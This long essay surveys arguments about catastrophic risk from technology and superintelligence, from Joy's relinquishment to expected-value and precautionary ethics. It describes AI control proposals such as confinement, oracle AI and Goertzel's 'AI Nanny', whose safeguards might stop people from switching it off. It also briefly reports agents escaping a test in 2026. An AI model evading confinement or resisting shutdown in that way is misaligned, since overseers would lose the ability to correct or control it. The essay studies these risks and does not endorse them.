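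In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley, objected that nothing copies itself regardless of its surroundings. Their example was an Australasian seaweed spreading across the Mediterranean floor, where it had no predators. The native seaweeds could not organise against it, as people can against a germ. They added that a virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs, and that the first tiny machines would be so fragile that they could work only in carefully controlled conditions.

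The objection is good against grey goo, which nobody has come close to making. It is weaker against an engineered germ, which could kill many people before it burned itself out. Against robots, Brown and Duguid relied mostly on the claim that computers were almost as far as ever from the common sense of a five-year-old. They reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 were asked to rate, from zero to five, the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, and collectively answered zero. This part of the reply is much less convincing now that computers can hold a conversation and do research.

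### Individuals and the brakes on technology

Building a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which few organisations can produce, but making a dangerous germ might require only information and a computer. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), Joy said that society could perhaps manage many companies with such power, but not every person in the world. He also thought that defence would fall behind attack, because everyone would need working protection and an attacker would need to find only one person without it.

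Joy was less clear about whom he feared. He told Salon that he worried about "crazy people", not commercial companies. In the interview with Walker the same year, he worried less about a villain than about an ordinary business venture causing a disaster nobody had foreseen. These dangers call for different remedies, because keeping powerful tools from the public would not prevent an accident inside a company.

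Joy wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, thought he had overlooked the ways society restrains technology because he looked only at the technology itself. In the 1950s, futurists had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and international treaties had greatly slowed the industry. In their longer reply of 2001, they added that as late as 1974 experts had predicted 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when the real number was about 100. Genetically modified crops had met similar resistance. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it turned up where it should not have been.

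These cases show that public opposition can stop a profitable technology, at least in some places. But much of the opposition to nuclear power followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and Joy was worried about accidents that society would not survive to learn from. Opposition kept most modified crops out of European fields, but it did not stop farmers in North and South America from planting more of them, or the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

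Brown and Duguid also suggested that warnings can prevent what they predict. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus forecast that population would outgrow the food supply, and they thought his warning had helped people avoid this. If they are right, Joy's warning could itself help prevent the outcome he feared. Their account gives people a reason to doubt that the worst will happen, but no reason to ignore such warnings. They noted that exaggerated warnings can do harm, since people also used Malthus's forecast to justify harsh laws against the poor.

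### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's example of people giving up a dangerous technology was biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. He explained the decision by noting that such weapons take great effort to invent but are easy to copy, so a country that developed them would be doing the hard part for its enemies and for terrorists. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and according to IFSH's *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), it gained its 189th member state in May 2025.

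The treaty is weak because nobody checks whether members obey it. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that checking is hard because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, so inspectors would often have to judge what its owners intended. Under the treaty, a country that suspects another of cheating can do little more than complain to the United Nations Security Council. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades.

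The precedent also supports less than Joy wanted. Countries gave up biological weapons but kept the science, including medical research on the same germs, while Joy also wanted to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Generals had doubted the military value of germs, which can infect their own troops, so countries lost little by renouncing the weapons. Joy acknowledged that the new technologies were commercial and would create enormous wealth, which makes them much harder to give up.

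### How much to relinquish

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers, and had helped bring them to his attention, but disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that giving up all technology, as the terrorist Ted Kaczynski demanded, was neither desirable nor possible. Giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would deprive cancer patients of treatments, and it was also impossible because thousands of separate projects were making things smaller for their own reasons. He thought a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it.

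This last argument concerns who does the research, not its speed. A ban might still slow a technology considerably without stopping it, because a secret laboratory has less money, fewer staff and no open market for its products. Whether the delay would be worth the loss of oversight depends on how much the work costs. A ban will mostly stop honest people if a student can do the work in a garage, but if the work needs a factory, it will stop nearly everyone who can't hide one.

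Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular designs and keep the field. He gave two examples from nanotechnology:

- Engineers would not build any device that could copy itself in the natural environment.
- A device that could copy itself would not carry its own instructions for doing so. It would have to fetch them each time from a secure central computer, which could refuse. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called this the broadcast architecture.

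A rule like this lets researchers keep most of the benefits, and an inspector can test a design against it. But Kurzweil admitted that the broadcast architecture would not work for an ordinary germ, because living things carry their own instructions. He gave no similar rule for intelligent software, which can copy itself without a factory. A machine smarter than its makers might also find a way to get the instructions from the central computer.

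Kurzweil offered computer viruses as evidence that people could cope. Viruses copy themselves, and some people predicted early on that they might destroy the networks they infected, yet the damage they did was worth less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to something deadly. They probably would, but a computer's owner can wipe the disk and restore a backup after a bad infection, and an average over many small losses is little help in predicting the worst one.

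Joy accepted that his remedy would be unpleasant. He told Salon that if individuals could not be free to use such power, society would have to restrict their actions, the information or the tools. He wondered about secret patents, which would let a company study a virus without publishing the details. He then compared the idea to Kafka, since people could infringe a patent they were not allowed to read. Brown and Duguid had such restrictions in mind when they warned that overestimating a threat can make civil liberties look like an expendable luxury.

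Max More, a philosopher who led a group of technology enthusiasts, attacked relinquishment more harshly in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He considered it unworkable because six billion people would never agree to it, and they had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. If only responsible people gave up the research, he argued, irresponsible people would be left with the power. The nuclear example only partly supports him. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but restrictions, though imperfect, kept the number low, and in 2026 it was nine.

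More also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring eternal life. Relinquishment looks similarly attractive if it requires little sacrifice and makes extinction much less likely. More rejected both premises. Billions of people were suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and he thought a partial ban would make disaster more likely. He added that survival alone was not enough for him, and that he might prefer the search for knowledge even if giving it up improved humanity's chances of surviving. The Terrans' complaint against the Cosmists applies to More too, because he would be choosing for everyone else.

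### The proactionary principle

More turned his objections into a general rule in 2004, after an online conference on the precautionary principle, which permits or requires action against a grave threat before anyone has proved it. *The Proactionary Principle* starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is valuable, even critical, to humanity. Under the principle, anyone who proposes a restriction should judge the risk by the available science, not popular fears, and count the losses the restriction would cause, including lost opportunities (Fight Aging!, 2004). People should also deal with known threats to health and the environment before hypothetical ones, and treat risks from technology on the same basis as risks from nature (Econlib, 2007).

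Counting lost opportunities is an improvement on any rule that looks only at harm, because a regulator who delays a medicine won't hear from the people it would have saved and can easily overlook them. Treating natural and technological risks alike is also sensible, since a plague that comes from a bat can do as much harm as one that comes from a laboratory.

More's rules can conflict when a threat is uncertain but irreversible. A later version of *The Proactionary Principle* gives priority to immediate threats over distant ones, more certain threats over less certain ones, and irreversible effects over temporary ones. It also recommends the measure with the highest expected value. Suppose pollution will certainly kill a million people, and a new machine has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion. The machine's expected toll is 80 million, so the rules on expected value and irreversibility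 put the machine first. The rule on certainty puts the pollution first, as does the rule on immediacy if the machine is some years away. More's rules therefore do not settle the case that worried Joy, and people could use them to defend either side.

The later version does contain one rule that supporters of a ban could adopt, and that the Erewhonians did not follow. Whoever imposes a restriction should set a date to review it, far enough ahead for conditions to have changed.

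### Amplifying human intelligence

Some writers who expected superintelligence looked for a way to shape its arrival instead of preventing it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did so in *The coming technological Singularity* (1993), seven years before Joy's essay. He predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards, an event he called the Singularity. No one had created a superintelligence by 2023, when the thirty years ended.

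Vinge did not think people could prevent the Singularity, because they are naturally competitive and the technology makes it possible. But he thought they could choose how it began. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start, though he admitted that nobody might know the right push. He suggested intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more intelligent, so that the first superhuman minds would be partly human. He thought this might be easier than building a mind from nothing, because it would build on the minds people already have. Among other projects, he proposed chess tournaments for teams of a person and a computer.

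Such tournaments did take place, and for some years a good team could beat the best computer playing alone. Then chess programs improved so much that the person added little or nothing. Amplification may therefore keep people in charge only while they still contribute something, and it does not stop the machine from improving without them.

The proposal assumes that amplified people would go on caring about everyone else. Vinge himself worried that it could produce a sinister elite, since people evolved to treat competition as deadly. It also needs much of the technology it is supposed to forestall. Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence, and all except improving the brain biologically depended largely on better computer hardware. A company that builds better computers for connecting to brains is also building better computers for running AI. The biological route avoids this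 problem but is slow, because a child born with an improved brain would still take about twenty years to grow up.

### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) agreed that people probably could not prevent a feasible technology with great commercial value, but he thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrived. Under differential technological development, governments and researchers speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. In biology, for instance, they would fund vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors that detect germs, and delay the development and spread of germ weapons.

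The order in which technologies arrive matters, as an example with invented dates shows. If anyone can make a deadly new germ from 2030 and a broad vaccine becomes available only in 2040, people are exposed for ten years. Delaying the germ by five years and bringing the vaccine forward by five would remove the gap, although both would still arrive. More's objection that nobody can enforce a permanent worldwide ban has less force here, because even an imperfectly enforced restriction can delay a dangerous technology.

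The proposal depends on telling protective research from dangerous research in advance, but the same discovery is often both. A scientist who learns how a virus escapes the immune system can use the knowledge to design a better vaccine or a worse virus, and an AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Protection that arrives on time may also not be good enough, which was Joy's point about burglar alarms. Present-day supporters of "defensive acceleration", who want to build protective technology faster, face the same problems.

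Differential development does not generally require building the technology it postpones. A government can fund vaccines without making germ weapons, for example. But differential development can also be a reason to build superintelligence sooner. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that a friendly superintelligence could help people deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would not help much with the dangers of superintelligence. If people built superintelligence first, they might have to survive only one great danger. This argument holds if the superintelligence is friendly and nanotechnology is close. By 2026 self-replicating nanomachines were still a distant prospect, so this reason for hurrying had largely disappeared.

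### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build human-level machines himself, proposed using an AI to delay superintelligence. He wondered in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) whether this might be the best way to reach a Singularity that respected human values, and developed the idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The AI Nanny would be only slightly more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of the world's robots. It would stop anyone from building a superintelligence, either permanently or until people understood how to do it well.

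Goertzel added safeguards. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its own design. According to *Nanny AI*, it would also have to reinterpret its goals when people asked it to, prevent any technological development that would hinder it, and hand control to another AI at a preset time.

The Nanny is attractive because it would solve the problem of enforcement. Human inspectors get tired, take bribes and answer to rival states, but a machine that watched everything could catch a small group working in secret.

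But the safeguards conflict with each other. If the Nanny blocks any technology that would hinder it, it might block the tools people need to switch it off. If it changes its goals when people ask, somebody has to decide whose requests count. The country that built it would in effect rule the others, so they would have reason to attack before it was finished. People would also have let the Nanny replace them in control for as long as it lasted, relying on its promise to step down.

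The Nanny depends more than any other proposal of the period on the technology it is meant to postpone. Its makers would have to build a machine cleverer than themselves, give it great power, and be sure it would stay within its limits. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on AI risk, objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. They may overstate this a little, since a machine that does not improve itself is more predictable to test. Even so, anyone able to build a safe Nanny would already have done much of the work the delay was supposed to make time for. Goertzel acknowledged that the Nanny would be risky but thought it might be a necessary evil.

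### The survey of 2014

By 2014 there were dozens of proposals, and few people had compared them. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey first published online in December 2014, gathered them in one place. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of tasks. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville.

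They described two ways AGI could become dangerous: a gradual loss of control, much like the one Kulveit and colleagues later described, and a sudden jump in the number or intelligence of the machines. Such a jump could come from a discovery that let AGI run on much less hardware, from machines designing faster hardware, or from software that improved itself. A good response would have to work in both cases, and many proposals suit only one. Regulators would have years to react to a gradual change but perhaps no time to react to a sudden one.

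Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals by where the protection comes from. Societal proposals change what people do, and range from ignoring the problem to banning AGI. External constraints limit what a finished machine can reach. Internal constraints shape the machine's goals. The table shows the seven proposals they judged most promising.

| Proposal | Kind | What it involves | When it would help |
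|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Societal | Governments control how researchers develop AGI | Medium term |
| Merging with machines | Societal | People enhance themselves to keep up | Medium term |
| Confinement | External | The AGI runs in a closed system with little outside contact | Medium term |
| Oracle AI | Internal | The AGI only answers questions | Medium term |
| Motivational weaknesses | Internal | The AGI has wants that make it easier to control, such as goals that are easy to satisfy | Medium term |
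| Value learning | Internal | The AGI learns what people value | Long term |
| Human-like architectures | Internal | The AGI's mind works like a human one | Long term |

They made this choice largely because they thought that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down, and that every moral theory so far would have bad results if a superintelligence carried it out. For example, a machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply. A machine that learned values from people, or had a humanlike mind, would not depend on a perfect written list. The medium-term proposals do not solve the problem of specifying values, but they could give researchers time to find something better by slowing the work down, limiting what a machine can do or helping people keep pace with it.

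Sotala and Yampolskiy's list included neither an outright ban nor the AI Nanny. Differential development fits under regulation, and Vinge's amplification is close to merging with machines, so the list included both in some form. Sotala and Yampolskiy offered their choices as a starting point and said they had no final answers. Confinement has since proved difficult even with machines well short of superintelligence, such as the OpenAI agents that escaped their test in 2026. Value learning has made more progress, since developers now routinely train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' answers. But a system trained this way may learn what people approve of, which is not always what they value.

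## 1979 to 2026: justifying action before the risk is known

Most of the proposals in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey would cost money, restrict freedom or delay things people want. Supporters could not say how likely the danger was, so they needed another reason to ask everyone to accept these sacrifices. Philosophers have mainly offered two kinds of justification. Precautionary rules give special weight to the worst outcome when nobody knows its probability. Expected-value arguments multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, even if that probability is a rough estimate, and recommend the action with the highest total.

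### The priority of the bad prognosis

In 1979 the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German. He argued that earlier ethics dealt mostly with neighbours and the near future because people's actions rarely reached further. He thought modern technology could permanently change the conditions of life for everyone, while knowledge of its effects lagged far behind. When forecasts conflicted and the existence of humanity was at stake, Jonas wanted people to act on the bad forecast.

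One of Jonas's reasons was that evolution takes small steps and can continue after mistakes, whereas engineers take large steps, and a large enough mistake leaves nobody to correct it. He also argued that technology gathers momentum, so people are freer at the first step than at the next, much as Butler's treatise had warned. Jonas accepted that nearly every action puts other people's interests at some risk, but he held that nobody may risk all of humanity, because future people cannot consent. He thought a statesman may risk everything to save his country from destruction, but not to improve a life that is already tolerable.

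This rules out the Cosmists' project, since people do not need artilects to survive. It also bears on replacement in control, because Jonas wanted to preserve genuine human life, including the capacity for responsibility, and a comfortable life under the rule of machines might not qualify. But the statesman's exception leaves a gap, because anyone who believes that only a superintelligence could prevent an engineered plague can claim that building one would avert an evil.

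A bigger problem is that anyone can make a gloomy forecast. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the earth. If the mere possibility of disaster is enough to justify stopping, physicists should have left the collider off. They had a good answer to the fear, because cosmic rays had been hitting the earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has such an answer for superintelligence, but a usable rule needs some way to dismiss fears like the one about the collider.

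### Conditions for avoiding the worst outcome

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to supply one in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He started from maximin, a rule that tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The economist John Harsanyi had ridiculed maximin with the case of a New Yorker who has a tedious job and is offered a much better one in Chicago. The plane to Chicago might crash, so maximin would keep him in New York. Gardiner borrowed conditions from John Rawls, the American political philosopher, and added a requirement of realism. On his account, people should follow maximin only when:

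- they do not know the probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the figures they have;
- they care little about any gain beyond what the safest option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The New Yorker should fly, because he knows that crashes are very rare and he cares a great deal about the better job.

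Superintelligence meets the condition about unknown probabilities fairly well, because estimates of the risk vary too widely to give a government much to calculate with. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes a survey of thousands of AI researchers, whose median estimate of extinction or something similarly bad was 5–10%, depending on the wording. The average was 15–20%, so some must have given much higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called this "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he could not rule extinction out but would rank it with aliens landing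 tomorrow.

The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy person with a good income may care little about what superintelligence could add, but someone dying of motor neurone disease may care more about it than about anything else. The condition would be easier to meet if more limited machines could deliver most of the medical benefits.

Hardly anyone apart from some successionists would accept extinction. But maximin also requires an option whose worst outcome is tolerable, and refusing to build might not be one if people then died of something a superintelligence would have prevented.

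Sceptics mostly attack the claim that the danger is realistic. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies", because each relies on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear weapons, engineered germs or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that each route required human action and that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles, but they also wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". Vermeer's point counts against precise probabilities, but a scenario can be realistic even if nobody can test every step in it. Gardiner's rule therefore still requires an argument about how AI might kill people, but a believable account is enough, and that is easier to give than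 a probability.

### Catastrophes on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice the risks that come easily to mind, overlook others, and tend to assume that nature is benign.

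The objection applies to both sides of the AI dispute. Building a superintelligence might cause human extinction. Forbidding it might leave people without a defence against an engineered plague, by the same reasoning Bostrom applied to nanotechnology. Countries might also go to war to enforce the ban. Someone who considers only the danger of building a superintelligence will think precaution obviously favours prohibition.

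The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the best reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires people to state which harms trigger the principle and how much evidence is enough, and then to reject any remedy that the same standard would rule out. Sunstein himself accepted a similar but narrower rule, which allows special precautions against catastrophes of unknown probability if people also take the precautions' drawbacks into account.

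Suppose the standard is a believable route to human extinction. If Hinton is right, building a superintelligence meets it. Going without one leaves people exposed to natural dangers, but humanity has survived those for about 300,000 years, so they are unlikely to wipe it out in the next fifty. Engineered germs are a more serious worry, but people can protect themselves in other ways, such as with vaccines and air filters. A ban that one nuclear power enforced by threatening another would be much harder to justify. Steel's test therefore supports caution about building a superintelligence but rules out some ways of imposing that caution, so it does not lead to Sunstein's paralysis.

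### Bostrom's calculation

Expected-value arguments need no special rule for the worst case, because large enough stakes can outweigh a low probability. The best-known version is in Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He supposed that people or their descendants could one day live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed 10¹³ stars, each able to support 10¹⁰ people, which gives 10²³ people alive at once. On those figures, each second of delay in settling the stars forgoes about 10¹⁴ possible lives.

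Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this argument appears to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last years or decades. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The calculation is short. Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives to settle the stars, *L* the number of years it could then enjoy them, and *d* the delay, with each year equally valuable. The future is worth *p* × *L* without the delay. If the delay raises the probability by one percentage point, the future is worth (*p* + 0.01) × (*L* − *d*). Setting the two equal gives the longest delay worth accepting:

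*d* = 0.01 × *L* / (*p* + 0.01)

If *L* is a billion years and the delay makes survival certain, the acceptable delay *d* is 10 million years. If survival is still uncertain with the delay, *d* is longer.

Such a calculation favours patience, even for Cosmists. It does not support a permanent ban on the technologies needed to settle the stars, because humanity would lose nearly all of the same value if it never left the earth. The calculation also gives a person who might live in a billion years the same weight as one alive now. Someone who thinks morality mainly concerns people who exist, or will exist whatever anyone does, can therefore reject it.

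### Tiny probabilities

In a later paper (2013), Bostrom assumed a smaller future of 10¹⁶ lives, all on earth. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a programme certain to save a million people. Many readers suspect that this reasoning is wrong, because nobody could tell whether such a tiny reduction had happened.

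The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed man asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fortune obtained by magic. Pascal does not believe him. The man replies that Pascal must allow some chance, however small, that the promise is true, and then increases the promised fortune until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Anyone who maximises expected value without limit can be robbed in this way by someone who promises a large enough reward.

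One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But thresholds create another problem, because many small risks can add up to a large one. If ten million households each do something with a one-in-two-million chance of starting a deadly fire, each may ignore its own risk under this threshold, yet the expected number of deadly fires is about five.

Whether superintelligence is a case of Pascal's mugging depends on who is deciding. If the danger is near 10%, a treaty among the main countries might change it by a percentage point or more, which is an ordinary probability. One citizen's letter to a newspaper might change it by a billionth of a point or less. But people accept similarly small odds when they vote, so the small odds don't show that the citizen should stay silent.

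### Cluelessness

A different objection is that nobody can tell whether an action will do more good or harm in the long run. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendants include Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and almost any action that affects who has children could have consequences on this scale. Lenman concluded that the foreseeable effects of an action are a tiny part of its total effects, so nobody can use them to determine which action has the best consequences.

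Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, answered part of this in 2016. The bandit had no more reason to expect that sparing the woman would lead to a tyrant than that killing her would, so he could let those possibilities cancel out. Greaves called this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, people have reasons to expect particular long-run effects, but the reasons conflict and nobody knows how to weigh them. For example, giving out bed nets saves children from malaria but also changes the future size of the population, which could be good or bad.

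Policies on AI look complex in this sense. If the United States paused AI development, its researchers might use the time to learn how to control the machines. But a less careful country might take the lead, or chips might accumulate and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. People have to investigate each one, and may still disagree afterward.

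### How long an effect lasts

Christian Tarsney modeled the worry about distant effects in "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" (2023). Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. In the model, someone acts now to make humanity's survival more likely, but each year there is some chance that a later event cancels the effect. For example, if people prevent extinction this century but something else causes it five hundred years later, the benefit lasts five hundred years.

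If the chance of a cancelling event is one in a thousand each year, an effect lasts a thousand years on average. Using that figure instead of a constant billion-year future cuts the delay worth accepting for one percentage point of safety from 10 million years to about ten. Tarsney also considered a civilisation that spreads through space. The value at stake then grows roughly with the cube of time, which can outweigh the falling chance that the effect lasts for much longer. He found that the case for acting on the far future held under many plausible assumptions. However, it might depend on small probabilities of enormous civilisations, which brings back Pascal's mugging.

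David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argued that advocates of reducing existential risk overstate its value. In "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), he considered a world in which every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of its future is *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*. If people remove all of this century's risk and the risk in later centuries stays the same, that value rises to *v* / *r*.

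| Risk per century | Expected future | After removing this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 5 centuries | 1 century |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 100 centuries | 1 century |

Protecting the world this century gains one century's worth of value, whatever the risk. Believing the world is very dangerous doesn't make that protection astronomically valuable, because later dangers would probably destroy what people saved.

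In a 2024 paper, "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", he added that writers often assume people can slightly lower the risk for all of time, when they can usually affect it only for the next century or so. To have even a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to keep extinction risk below about one in two million per century. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk for this century at one in six.

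The sums become astronomical again if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Some people expect a friendly superintelligence to make us safer by guarding against every other danger. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Anyone who relies on this hope has a reason to build the machine as well as a reason to fear building it badly.

### If the danger is only years away

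Most of these objections concern people who do not exist yet. But if Hubinger is roughly right about the next decade, the eight billion people now alive are at risk. Reducing the danger by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation, even without counting future lives. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued similarly in 2023 that the kind of cost-benefit analysis governments use for road safety already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

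Thorstad's and Tarsney's calculations then matter much less, because saving eight billion people is worth a great deal even if something else ends humanity in the year 3000. Lenman's bandit also matters less, since a person can have good reason to prevent a massacre without knowing what the survivors' descendants will do. Pascal's mugging still applies to very small chances, but not to a one-in-ten danger that a government could noticeably reduce.

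Complex cluelessness still applies, because people may not know whether a pause would make the next ten years safer. So does the objection that the 10% is unreliable. Delay also becomes more harmful. About 60 million people die each year, so if a superintelligence would prevent every death, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting only about sixteen months. That assumption is extremely favorable to building the machine, but models of when to build have to assume some number of preventable deaths during the wait.

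### Probabilities without a method

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact by counting past impacts and calculating orbits from the laws of physics. AI forecasters, they argued, have neither past cases nor a theory, so they rely on personal judgement. Nobody can check how well they predict rare disasters, because a good record on elections or oil prices may not carry over.

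In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record on ordinary predictions) gave 0.38%. The two groups argued for months, with rewards for persuading each other, but hardly changed their estimates. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports a criticism from Marcus, a cognitive scientist, that most insiders who forecast doom know very little about the fields, such as biology, from which they expect it to come.

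The critics are right that a forecaster who puts the risk at 12% has no method that would show 6% to be wrong. The critics' policy conclusion needs more argument. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey written against the sceptics, reply that it can be possible to prepare for something that is hard to predict, and they compare waiting for certainty to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. But banning a whole technology costs far more than buying an extinguisher. Narayanan and Kapoor also question the legitimacy of acting on such estimates, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and one person's feeling that the risk is 20% is hard to examine.

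A related objection is that stories of extinction depend on too many steps. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker objects that people who fear AI add "one dubious assumption after another". If a story needs five things to happen and each has an even chance, given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of about 3%. Yampolskiy (2021), in an earlier survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, stresses that there are many routes to disaster, including someone building a malicious machine on purpose. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a total probability of about 26%. The routes are not independent, though, because most of them need a very capable AI and would fail together if nobody built one. Neither calculation settles how likely disaster is, but the second shows why refuting a single story is not enough to dismiss the risk.

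Yampolskiy also compares people who dismiss the risk to those who deny climate change, and likens a sudden superintelligence to a rise of 100 degrees in a week. The comparison is unfair to the sceptics, because scientists have measured the warming, whereas Yampolskiy himself accepts that nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist. He argues more convincingly that the people who know most about building AI work for companies that profit from it and may not be experts in safety. This gives outsiders a reason to question both the industry's reassurances and its alarming estimates.

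### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose an alternative to policies that depend on a forecast. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms and hospitals adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from unforeseen harms. Governments would protect whistleblowers, strengthen computer networks, defend against engineered germs and require companies to report incidents. These measures would help whether the harm came from an AI, a criminal or a hostile state.

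They contrast this with nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would create a single point of failure. If only two companies are allowed to build the most capable systems, a flaw in one could affect everybody, and few outsiders could find it.

Resilience doesn't require people to know which disaster is coming, so it suits cases where the risk is unknown. It works well against harms that start small, such as a break-in at one bank, but helps much less against a disaster that kills everyone the first time. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that slow adoption will give people time to notice and react, but this makes resilience depend on a forecast. The acceleration in research that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 doesn't refute that forecast, since faster research doesn't necessarily mean faster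 adoption, but it makes relying on resilience alone riskier.

### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on these questions. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thought such events reward clever put-downs. He called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", including one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports that Pinker conceded in the letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He takes seriously the dangers of biological terrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints, and would address them with careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control.

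Pinker's main theoretical point was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied that his argument required only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will probably be better still. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also recalled a spoof paper "proving" that no machine can be larger than a person, because a thing may be long but thin. A cruise ship is clearly larger than a person, even if other comparisons are borderline.

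Alexander has the stronger argument about ability. In 2022 he predicted that larger models would stop making simple mistakes in arithmetic, and they did. But despite the comparison with ships, a superintelligence would still be limited by what it knew. To design a deadly germ, it would have to find out how the germ behaved in people, and some experiments take months however clever the experimenter is. We also can't tell what a machine would want just from knowing that it is more intelligent.

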